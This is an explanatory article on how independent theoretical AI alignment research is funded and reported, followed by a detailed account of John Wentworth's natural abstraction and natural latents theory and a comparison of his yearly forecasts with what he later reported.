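# Solo theoretical alignment agendas: independent grants, self-set milestones and outside checks

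## How one researcher's alignment theory is paid for and reported

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the work consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, test how it behaves and change the training. Theoretical alignment researchers instead look for definitions and theorems about agents, concepts and values, before anyone has a system to test the results on. They might ask what it means for a machine to have a goal, when two very different minds would divide the world into the same objects, or how well a learner can do in an environment too complicated for it to represent. They hope the answers will also hold for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

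Some of this research is done through solo agendas. A research programme is a solo agenda if one person sets its direction, so that it would change course if that person changed their mind about the right question. A few collaborators or students may also work on it. The person may live on grants, draw a salary from a non-profit or head a small organisation. John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski each lead a solo agenda.

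Programmes like these fit awkwardly into the two places that employ most researchers. University departments tend to hire and promote people based on publications that specialists in an established field can judge, and a theory that draws on learning theory, information theory and philosophy may not belong to any single field. A doctoral student also needs a supervisor with money for the topic. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia, changed advisers to study how AI agents can report accurately on their own actions, but his new adviser had no grant to support him. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported grant fund run by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, paid him $90,000 to finish.

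Companies can afford to fund alignment theory but usually want researchers to do other work. Richard Ngo was a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, where his continued work would have been mostly engineering, as Asya Bergal explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). The fund offered him up to $150,000 to work on the philosophy of machine learning instead. He did that work as a doctoral student at Cambridge, which shows that universities can host such researchers, but he needed outside funding because he had applied too late for the university's own.

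### One grant from application to renewal

The LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth a total of just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it. The average grant was about $43,000. Just over a third of the money went out between January 2022 and April 2023, when the managers paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million and accepted half of the applications they did not reject at first sight.

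Applicants described a project and asked for a sum, often to cover a salary for a set number of months. One manager then handled each application. Most managers worked part-time and spent the rest of their week on the kind of work the fund supported. They read applicants' earlier writing, interviewed them and asked other researchers for references. For theoretical work, the decision could depend mostly on those references. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's application in 2020, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he did not fully understand her agenda and had relied mainly on what other researchers told him. Successful applicants commonly received about 70% of what the managers thought they could earn in industry. Grants commonly covered six months' pay, including one Wentworth received in 2021.

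Joe Collman was an independent researcher working on "amplification", a family of proposals for using AI systems to help supervise a strong AI system, and on the related idea of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The LTFF funded him in November 2019 and September 2020, and when that money ran out, it gave him another $35,000 in July 2021. Adam Gleave, the manager who evaluated the renewal, explained his reasons in *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues.

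Gleave credited Collman with several valuable insights, especially a problem with debate that was new to the literature. He also thought Collman's new design was promising. It split a debater into separate agents and kept one behind a "veil of ignorance", but Gleave could not assess it fully because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. Gleave was hesitant because he would usually want to see a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding, and he could point to little in Collman's case. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because high-risk problems may yield nothing at first, but warned that he would put more weight on concrete output in any future renewal.

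Collman's work was therefore assessed when he asked for more money, largely by one informed person who read what existed and talked to him. A researcher's chances also depended on how much money the fund had. At the end of 2022, when less money was available, the managers raised the standard for grants. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. A researcher could therefore lose a renewal even if their work had not got worse.

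### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its round at the end of 2019 distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The organisers expected to distribute $34.92 million in the 2025 round, about as much as the LTFF gave away over its entire existence.

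SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Applications first go to "Speculators", trusted people with their own budgets, who can approve an early payment called a Speculation Grant. Applications without one are not guaranteed further consideration. A panel of "Recommenders" then evaluates the applications. For each one that interests them, they draw a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much money the applicant already has. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each. Software combines the curves into grant amounts, the Recommenders debate and redraw their curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final result.

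The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* itemizes the funding recommended for research led by James Payor. That year, six Recommenders worked on the main track, three on a track for projects concerned with freedom, and three on a track for projects concerned with fairness. The main track recommended $105,000 for Payor's research, the freedom track $34,000 and the fairness track nothing. A simulated extra Recommender, which averages all the Recommenders' curves, added $63,000, bringing the total to $202,000. Payor had already been awarded a Speculation Grant of $210,000, slightly more than that total.

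Grants under this system do not need a committee's agreement, so support from a few enthusiasts can be enough. In the same round, the main track recommended $17,000 for a research group called Alignment in Complex Systems, while the freedom track recommended $689,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund staff tell past recipients that they must apply afresh, that the Recommenders change every round and that new readers may hold different opinions. Because a round takes six to eight months, a researcher who relies on these grants may have to apply again before there is much to show from the last one. A different sum the second time does not necessarily mean that anyone thinks the work has got better or worse.

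For legal reasons, SFF cannot recommend money for an individual unless a charity has agreed to act as "fiscal sponsor", receiving the grant and passing it on. Wentworth's 2025 money goes through Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that Habryka runs.

On Manifund's website, researchers post proposals, and individual donors, or "regrantors" to whom a donor has given a budget, decide whether to fund them without going through a panel. Much of this is public. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* category page shows who proposed each project and how much it has raised, down to sums as small as the $657 for a set of forecasting meetups in Washington. However, a donor who funds a project has not necessarily checked its proofs.

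### The closure of the LTFF

In 2026 the LTFF's managers stepped down and closed the fund. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that several managers had other work they thought more useful. The writer was also tired of the legal trouble that unusual grants, including some to individuals, caused for the host charity. The same kind of problem had come up in 2021, when the managers passed Wentworth's six-month grant to a private donor because they feared that open-ended research might stray outside what a charity could fund.

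About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million as a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply to the new fund, and its grants will typically stay below $150,000. But its founders argue that the field is short of organisations above all, which is not an obvious reason to fund a theorist who wants to work alone.

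Much of the larger share goes through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 on the same principles as the S-Process. It accepts individuals without a charity behind them. In *Lightcone Commons*, he wrote that he planned to hold a round every three months. He expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with results due by 22 October. When two funders like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest.

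The same few people hold several roles in this system. Habryka evaluated grants for the LTFF, his team helped build SFF's software, his non-profit sponsors Wentworth, and he now runs the platform that took over the LTFF's live applications. One commenter on the closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers, and thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable if people recognised it. These ties do make it harder to get an independent opinion.

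### What grantees owe, and what the public gets to read

For years the LTFF published unusually frank accounts of its reasoning, and Gleave's on Collman is typical. They are a limited record of research. The managers wrote most of them to explain why they were making a grant, so the accounts describe what they hoped for. The managers discussed what had come of the money only in renewals and occasional later notes.

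Grantees could also stay out of the public reports. When the managers made their first anonymous grant, in November 2020, they worried that it would weaken their accountability to donors, and they asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no tie to the fund, to review it. By July 2021 public reports had become optional for every grantee. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total asked not to have public reports. Some reported grants left out the recipient's name. For example, Bergal and colleagues listed $90,000 in late 2021 for six months of independent work by somebody "with a strong track record in AI alignment", and outsiders cannot connect that payment with a result. The write-ups also grew shorter as the number of grants rose. When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the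 wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund was operating.

The successor's managers promise quarterly reports that give totals for all grants and explain the reasons for some of them. They promise the first report before the end of 2026. They will keep a grant out of the public database if they and the grantee agree that the work needs privacy. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators choose who sees their assessments, so a careful critique of a research programme may reach a funder but not the public.

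The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks for less. It publishes the names and sums for most of its recommendations, and by default grantees must release any resulting work under open licences. But its staff say that they require no reports themselves, that the organisation that pays out the money may set its own terms, and that in general SFF "does not track grantee activity after a grant". The fullest public account of how a solo agenda went is therefore usually the one the researcher chooses to write.

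### Three questions about progress

Such an account can bear on three separate questions, and a reader can easily take an answer to one for an answer to another.

A competent mathematician can determine whether a result is correct without having any opinion about AI, provided the researcher has written out the proof. Many progress posts contain sketches and conjectures, which remain unverified however confident the author sounds.

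A reader has to know the neighbouring fields to judge whether a theorem is new and important. A correct theorem may restate something information theorists proved decades ago, or rest on assumptions so strong that hardly anything satisfies them.

No proof can settle whether a researcher's theoretical work brings safe AI nearer. That depends on what future AI systems will be like and which part of the alignment problem is hardest, and well-informed people disagree about both. A theorem can be correct and new but never apply to a real system, and a flawed argument sometimes leads others to the right question.

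Gleave's few paragraphs on Collman touch on all three. He thought the problem with debate was new, but that debate had more pressing ones. He couldn't judge whether the veil-of-ignorance design worked as Collman argued, because there was no write-up. His statement that the proposal had "significant potential" was a forecast about its eventual use, and the renewal depended in good part on that forecast.

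The same distinction between correctness and usefulness applies to self-set milestones, which are results, dates or probabilities that a researcher names in advance without a funder asking for them. A promise to prove a certain theorem by the spring concerns correctness, and an outside check (an assessment by someone who neither runs the programme nor depends on it) can establish fairly quickly whether the researcher kept it. A promise that the theorem will let engineers read the concepts inside a trained network two years later concerns usefulness, and it can fail even if the researcher proves the theorem on time.

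## Natural abstraction: what John Wentworth's programme claims and has proved

John Wentworth wants a mathematical theory of concepts good enough for people to find those concepts inside a trained AI system. He begins with physics, where some summaries of a system seem to suit any observer. The simplest case, he explains in *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas.

The gas molecules keep colliding, and every collision multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, a mistake in the twentieth decimal place would ruin the prediction after about twenty collisions. Even a superintelligence would start with some error about a real gas. But the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so those three numbers remain useful for prediction. After a short time, the best prediction anyone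 can make comes from putting them into the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds in a gas.

A human, an alien and a machine would all arrive at this summary, even if their minds worked quite differently, because of how the gas behaves. Wentworth calls a summary a natural abstraction when many different minds would arrive at it because it holds the information that matters elsewhere.

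### Two hypotheses

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed that most human concepts, like the energy of the gas, summarise what is relevant far away, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the programme by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, splits the hypothesis into an empirical claim about minds and a mathematical claim about information.

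The empirical claim, called the universality hypothesis, is that many minds learn similar abstractions. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a spinning gear. Different minds might track its speed of rotation, its mass or its temperature, but none would track the thermal motion of one particular atom. The things worth tracking should also be fairly distinct. A mind might have separate concepts of rotation and temperature, but not a concept of three times the rotation plus twice the temperature. And a mind that lacked one of these concepts could learn it when it became relevant, as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples. The hypothesis can help with alignment only if all this is true of machine-learning systems as well as people.

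To establish universality, researchers have to study what people, animals and networks actually learn, rather than gases. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. This is good evidence about humans, but humans have very similar brains, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of minds. The evidence about artificial networks is more mixed.

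The mathematical claim, called the redundant information hypothesis, is that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. Information is redundant when many parts of a system contain it. For example, a gear's speed of rotation is redundant because an observer could estimate it from any small patch of metal, using the speed of the atoms there and the patch's distance from the axle. The exact velocity of one atom is not redundant, because it can't be estimated from distant patches.

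Most information should fail this test because physical interactions are local. An effect has to pass through everything in between to reach a distant place, and every step adds noise. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each of the cat's hairs, whose effects are lost in the noise before they reach the mouse.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Two minds might share a concept because they learned from the same teachers, even if the concept is not redundant in the world. Some redundant quantities are not concepts that anyone uses. For example, an observer could also measure that odd mixture of rotation and temperature from any patch of the gear. Wentworth's theorems give information-theoretic conditions under which one summary determines another, but they do not prove that real minds will learn those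 summaries.

### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose each player passes on a yes-or-no message correctly 90% of the time. After twenty steps, the message is correct only about 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A message survives a long line only if almost every player passes it on almost perfectly.

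Wentworth applies this to physical systems by dividing them into layers M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, which might be shells of air around a hot toaster or snapshots of the gas at successive moments. He chooses the layers so that M₀ can affect a later layer only through the ones in between, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, which measures how much one reveals about the other, cannot rise as n increases and cannot fall below zero. It must therefore approach a limit, and close to that limit each step loses almost no information about M₀.

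Jenner and colleagues wrote a formal proof for variables that are either discrete or have a probability density. For every layer there is a function fₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information in Mₙ about M₀. As n grows, these summaries converge on a single random variable. The energy of the gas is an especially simple example, because it stays exactly the same from one snapshot to the next.

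In other systems the summaries match only in the limit. For example, someone might cut two new pieces of string to match an old one, discard the old one, and repeat this with each new piece. Every cut adds a small error, so after many rounds no single piece is a reliable record of the original length. But the number of pieces doubles each round and their errors partly cancel, so the average length changes less and less.

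The theorem gives researchers a practical hint to look for quantities that stay equal from layer to layer, which is easier than working out how every part of a system depends on every other. But its limits matter for the later progress claims. It concerns infinitely distant layers, a different choice of layers can give a different summary, and the summary need not be short. For example, if every step preserved the whole message, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would be the whole message.

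### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The gas does have a short summary, and Wentworth wanted to know what else must be true of a system when a short summary is enough. Statisticians already had an answer for simple cases. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, a statistician needs only the sample mean and sample variance, however many measurements there are. Those two numbers are a sufficient statistic, which means they contain everything in the data that is relevant to the estimate.

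The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem identifies the distributions that allow this. As Wentworth explains in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, it applies to independent samples x₁, x₂, … from one distribution with unknown parameters Θ. A sufficient statistic of fixed size exists if and only if the distribution has "exponential family" form:

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ)ᵀ Σᵢ g(xᵢ) ) · Πᵢ h(xᵢ)

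The data and the parameters appear together only in the exponential, where the summary of the data is the sum of g(xᵢ). The term Z(Θ) just makes the probabilities add up to one. For a coin, g(xᵢ) can be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the summary is the number of heads.

A reader commented on the post that Wentworth had left out the condition that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. If a computer picks numbers uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest number so far is a sufficient statistic, but the uniform distribution does not have exponential form.

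Wentworth's generalisation drops the requirement that the samples be independent, which the interacting parts of a physical system rarely satisfy. It covers large collections of continuous variables that each interact directly with only a few others. If such a system has a short sufficient statistic for its parameters, its distribution has exponential form for all but a limited set of variables. Jenner and colleagues proved a version of this, though some technical conditions still need tidying up.

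The gas fits the pattern, since the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution is an exponential function of energy. Distributions like this are also easy to store and calculate with. Wentworth therefore hoped to show that, given a system's natural abstractions, its low-level details generally follow a distribution of this form. He needed a further proof, because the generalised theorem is about estimating parameters, not redundancy. He later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof connecting the theorem to redundancy was wrong.

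### Redundancy under resampling

Wentworth also wanted a definition of abstraction that did not depend on a choice of layers. His definition uses Gibbs sampling, which picks one of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ that describe a system at random, replaces its value with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. If the final values still contain information about the starting values, more than one variable must have contained that information. Wentworth defines the amount of redundant information as the mutual information between the starting values and the eventual result, I(X⁰; X^∞).

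The smallest example is a coin and a written note of how it landed. If someone deletes the coin's value, they can restore it from the note, and if they delete the note, they can rewrite it from the coin, so the original result can survive forever. But if the note has a 10% chance of being wrong, each round of resampling risks losing the result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains.

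Redundancy is usually a matter of degree. Suppose n people measure a stick, each with an error of about σ. Each round of resampling moves the estimated length by roughly σ/√n, and after T rounds it has drifted by about σ√(T/n). With a million measurements and a hundred rounds, the drift is a hundredth of σ, but the original length is lost if there are far more rounds than measurements. Wentworth deals with this by considering infinitely large systems, but he left open how to combine the limits of infinitely many variables and infinitely many rounds.

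He then argued for a stronger version of the Telephone Theorem. If each part of a system interacts directly only with its neighbours, distant parts should be independent of each other given the quantities that survive resampling, no matter how one chooses the layers between them. For example, an observer who knows how fast the gear is turning learns nothing more about how the atoms rattle on one side by studying how they rattle on the other. Wentworth aimed for a physicist's standard of rigour rather than a mathematician's. Jenner and colleagues could give only a sketch of this argument, and Wentworth told them he was less confident in his specific definitions of redundancy than in most of his other claims.

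One of those definitions uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps a model explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Wentworth suggested that an abstraction might be the smallest latent variable that makes all the parts of a system independent. Natural latents, which he developed with David Lorell, combine this idea with redundancy and replace the infinite limits with explicit error terms.

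### Natural latents

In their paper, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Wentworth and Lorell consider a system with two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions.

Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Anything that one part reveals about the other must therefore be in Λ.

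Redundancy requires each part to determine Λ without help from the other. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation requires Λ to include all the information that the parts share, and redundancy keeps out anything found in only one part. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to satisfying both conditions. An observer can estimate it from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once the observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

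Exact natural latents exist only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity on which they always agree perfectly. Real systems seldom behave so neatly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors and measure them in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. The error in mediation must be no larger than ε_med:

D_KL( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε_med

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two parts, it equals the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still have when Λ is known. The error in redundancy must be no larger than ε_red:

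H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy of Λ given X₁, which measures how uncertain an observer who has seen only X₁ remains about Λ. If both errors are zero, the conditions reduce to the exact ones.

### A coin, 1,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the conditions with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. A coin works the same way with simpler arithmetic. In 1,000 flips of the coin, X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ is the last 500. The candidate for Λ is the coin's bias p, the probability of heads.

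An observer who does not know p can learn a lot about one half from the other. If the first half has 400 heads, the second will probably have about 400 too. But the flips are independent given p, so an observer who already knows that p is 0.8 learns nothing more about the second half from the first, and mediation holds exactly.

The proportion of heads in each half also gives an estimate of p. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/500), which is about 0.022 when p is near 0.5. The estimates from the two halves will usually be within about 0.06 of each other, so redundancy holds approximately. It would not hold if X₁ and X₂ were single flips, because one flip gives very little information about p. This is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

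Even 500 flips cannot determine every digit of p, so the redundancy condition only makes sense for a rounded bias. If the bias is 0.5 and the observer rounds to the nearest tenth, either half gives the right answer about 97 times in 100. But rounding weakens mediation a little. If the observer knows only that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55, 270 heads in the first half suggests that the bias is near the upper end and that the second half will also have more than 250 heads. Finer rounding improves mediation but weakens redundancy. The rounded bias is also harder to determine when the true bias is near a rounding boundary.

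The exact total number of heads is a worse summary than a rough estimate of the bias because it fails both conditions. Neither half reveals the total, and the halves are not independent given the total. If the total is 510 and the first half has 260 heads, the second half must have 250. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same framework, made this point about a die. The small uncertainty in an estimate of the bias is useful because it removes the fine detail in the exact counts.

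### When one agent can translate another's concepts

The central result about natural latents starts from a simpler theorem. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation for X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Then Λ determines Λ′. Both parts contain Λ′, and everything the parts have in common must be in Λ, so Λ′ must be in there too. In the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell obtain a bound on the uncertainty that remains:

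H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

They work this out for a coin that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with any bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Mediation is exact, so ε_med is zero. Λ′ can nearly always be determined from the second batch alone, with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, which is like being a little over 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. The bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, which is another reason to use a few large ones.

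The main theorem, "Guaranteed Translatability", is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same system using their own latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. They may think about the system in completely different ways, but the theorem assumes that they divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about those parts. It also assumes that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, which means that it fully explains how the parts are related.

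Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Λ_B could work out Λ_A, whatever Λ_B turns out to be. By the theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

If Λ_A is a natural latent, it satisfies redundancy. Λ_B satisfies mediation, so by the simpler theorem Λ_B determines Λ_A. For the other direction, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He can likewise use X₂. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ_A on its own, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell show that the argument also works when the conditions hold only approximately.

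The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice tracks the temperature of a gas and Bob tracks every molecule in one chunk of it, Bob can work out the temperature, but Alice cannot work out the molecules' positions. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's from its own.

This is attractive for alignment because Alice can check her own concept without seeing inside Bob's mind. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, she could know in advance that the system's model contains the information her concept refers to, but she would still have to find it. The theorem guarantees that a function from Λ_B to Λ_A exists, but it gives no method for finding the function and no guarantee that it can be computed in a reasonable time. The theorem also does not apply when no natural latent exists. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* called it an open question which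 kinds of environment and agent lead to many natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real minds to use natural latents when such latents exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which should suit any system with limited room to pass information along. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with faulty or missing inputs. This is a plausible argument for the universality hypothesis, but they present it as an intuition and do not prove it.

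### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's plan for alignment is to understand abstraction and agency well enough to interpret AI systems reliably, look through a system's internal concepts for a good target, and then "Retarget the Search". The last step assumes that a capable AI system contains a general search process that can find plans for many different goals. Engineers would identify the part that specifies the goal and replace its contents with the concept they had chosen. That concept might be human values, if they turn out to be a natural abstraction that the system has already learned. Engineers could then connect the system's own representation of human values to the search instead of defining those values from scratch.

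The theorems cover only some of this. Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents help show what information has to pass between parts of a system but help much less with how to represent it. They may identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, without giving the law that relates them. He thinks researchers can make progress either by continuing to study physical systems or by training different networks on real-world data and looking for regularities in how the networks represent it. He considers the work on networks less developed.

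Several readers of the 2025 update doubted that the last step would work even if the rest succeeds. One argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may not be natural for an AI system. The way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how their minds are built. In that case, engineers would have to point the system at something more indirect, such as what people would want after much more thought, and the system might have no simple concept of that.

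Another commenter objected that a mind may not store its goal in any single place. People's values come from many habits, drives, principles and relationships, tangled up with how they understand the world. The commenter imagined trying to edit a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is much simpler to describe than human values, but no small change to a brain seems likely to make someone carry it out. The commenter expected the values of advanced AI systems to be similarly scattered.

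A reply pointed out that people can easily plan for goals quite different from their own, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for themselves. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, which means repeatedly directing the same abilities at new targets. If engineers could intervene in that process, they might be able to direct it at a target of their choice and keep it there.

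The objector accepted this for short periods but not for long ones. A clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food and edited to work on a particular problem in number theory, would eventually wonder why they were doing it. An editor could try to remove the tendency to ask such questions, but a mathematician needs to ask open-ended questions about what is worth working on. False memories of a promised reward might help, but anyone who could make the promise convincing could perhaps offer a real reward instead. A deep fascination with the problem might work for someone already close to it, but would be much harder to create if the problem were unfamiliar.

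The reply shows that a general planner can take on a temporary goal, which makes retargeting less far-fetched. But Wentworth's plan needs a goal that lasts while the system learns and perhaps changes itself, and people's ability to imagine other goals is weak evidence for that. The objection also relies heavily on human minds, and an AI system might keep its goals more separate from its other abilities. Natural latents cannot settle this, because they concern which information about the world a mind must have, not what it does with that information. After several hours on the island example, the objector was somewhat more hopeful about retargeting a mind towards a well-defined research problem, though the mind would lose perhaps nine-tenths of its effectiveness. Retargeting towards human values still looked harder, because the edit would have to last through all the system's later changes.

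## Wentworth's yearly plans set against what happened

Nobody can try retargeting an AI system's search until the theory of abstraction is much further along. John Wentworth first said how long he expected that to take in *The Plan*, posted at the end of 2021. He has posted an update every December since, including *The Plan − 2022 Update*, *The Plan − 2023 Version* and *The Plan − 2025 Update*. As of August 2026, he had not posted that year's update, which would normally come in December.

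### The forecasts

Wentworth's original plan had two serious steps. The first was to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and what it means for them to have goals. The second was to build an AI system that learns human values correctly and acts on them, which he called "ambitious value learning". His median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, would arrive in 10 to 15 years. He gave the plan a better than 50% chance of working before AGI killed everyone.

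Wentworth's optimism depended on alignment researchers gaining a general roadmap and a set of tools, as physicists did once they could measure temperature. He expected this within about five years, though researchers did not yet know which questions to ask or which approximations they could trust. He wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that could find the natural abstractions in a trained network or a simulated world and display them in a standard form. Researchers could then check whether a network had a concept of a tree, or of human values. He expected to have at least a workable paradigm himself, but was less sure "whether anyone else jumps on board".

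Wentworth's nearest milestone was a set of efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, which he hoped to be ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then use them for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, while he moved on to the next theoretical problem.

Wentworth expected most of the work to go into turning mathematical results into methods that work on real systems, which he calls crossing the theory-practice gap. He thought this would be very hard only the first few times. Once engineers had made one field-effect transistor work, for example, they could invent other solid-state devices without much new theory.

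A year later he said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with about three spent on the core theory, five on crossing the gap, and some overlap between the two. His public forecast was more cautious because projects usually run into unpleasant surprises.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What Wentworth later reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 50% chance that the plan works in time | 2021 | Before AGI, which he expected around 2031–2036 | "Definitely below 50%" (December 2024) |
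| Algorithms for computing abstractions, ready to demonstrate | 2021 | Mid-2022 | "Basically didn't happen" (December 2022) |
| A shared paradigm for alignment research | 2021 | About the end of 2026 | He had largely given up hope of one (December 2024) |
| Core theory of agents | 2021, published in 2022 | About the end of 2024 | Still looking for the next "foothold" on abstraction (December 2025) |
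| The whole plan, including practical methods | 2021, published in 2022 | About the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | 2022 | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | No explicit verdict |
| A simple product built on an image generator, if the tests succeed | 2023 | No date | The first attempt failed (December 2024) |

### Tests on simulated worlds and small networks

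Some years before the 2023 post, Wentworth tested a simple version of an idea that many alignment theorists start with, which is to find a part of the world that behaves like an agent, work out its goal from its behaviour, and then pursue that goal. He looked for a simple probabilistic model hidden in equations that biologists had fitted to the way swimming *E. coli* bacteria respond to chemicals. He could solve for the model, but the answer was extremely unstable because the data did not come close to determining which model was right.

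Wentworth concluded that his definition left out something people assume when they call a bacterium an agent. One possibility was that the variables in an agent's world model must correspond to real things in its environment. To make that precise, he needed a theory of what counts as a thing in an environment, which natural abstraction is supposed to provide.

In 2022 Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and people watching quickly come to see them as objects. A successful method should find such patterns without being told what to look for. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he reported that the attempts "basically did not work".

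He had more success with a neural network that generates images. He tried to calculate what he called "local" natural abstractions in it and said this "worked quite well". He later explained that the network was a small one for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He had not written up either experiment when he reported the results, so readers could not see what he had computed or why one attempt went better.

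Wentworth also had less time for this work than he had planned. He accepted almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he called a mistake. He also spent more time training new researchers, mostly through a mentoring programme called MATS, and writing introductory arguments about alignment. His account does not make clear how much of the delay to the algorithms was because the method failed and how much was because he was busy. But he did not think he needed more experiments. An experiment took him days or a couple of weeks, while new theory took much longer, and he said he had learned enough from the results for the time being.

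By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a regular way of testing ideas. They would imagine a rigid object in a simulation and describe it in several ways, such as a set of connected particles or a region of space where small cells light up whenever part of the object is inside them. The simulation might also periodically replace the particles with a new set representing the same object. A good theory should recognise one object throughout, even as the variables describing it change. Most ideas needed more work after being tested this way.

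They programmed the surviving ideas and tested them in small simulations of the Game of Life, the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours) and equations for chemicals that react as they spread. Wentworth listed these tests in *The Plan − 2023 Version* as a way to check the theory against reality, but did not give their results.

### The image editor and the fluid simulator

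In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. They started with a standard image-generating network and wanted to find natural latents among its internal variables, so that a user could change one of those variables instead of the pixels. If natural latents matched human concepts, the user could, for example, move a person's head and the rest of the picture would adjust to fit. Wentworth hoped customers would show him where the theory worked and where it didn't.

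The two researchers tried to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap by choosing the easiest and crudest option at each step. They thought this might work, and that they would learn something useful if it didn't. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. By the end of 2024, both considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

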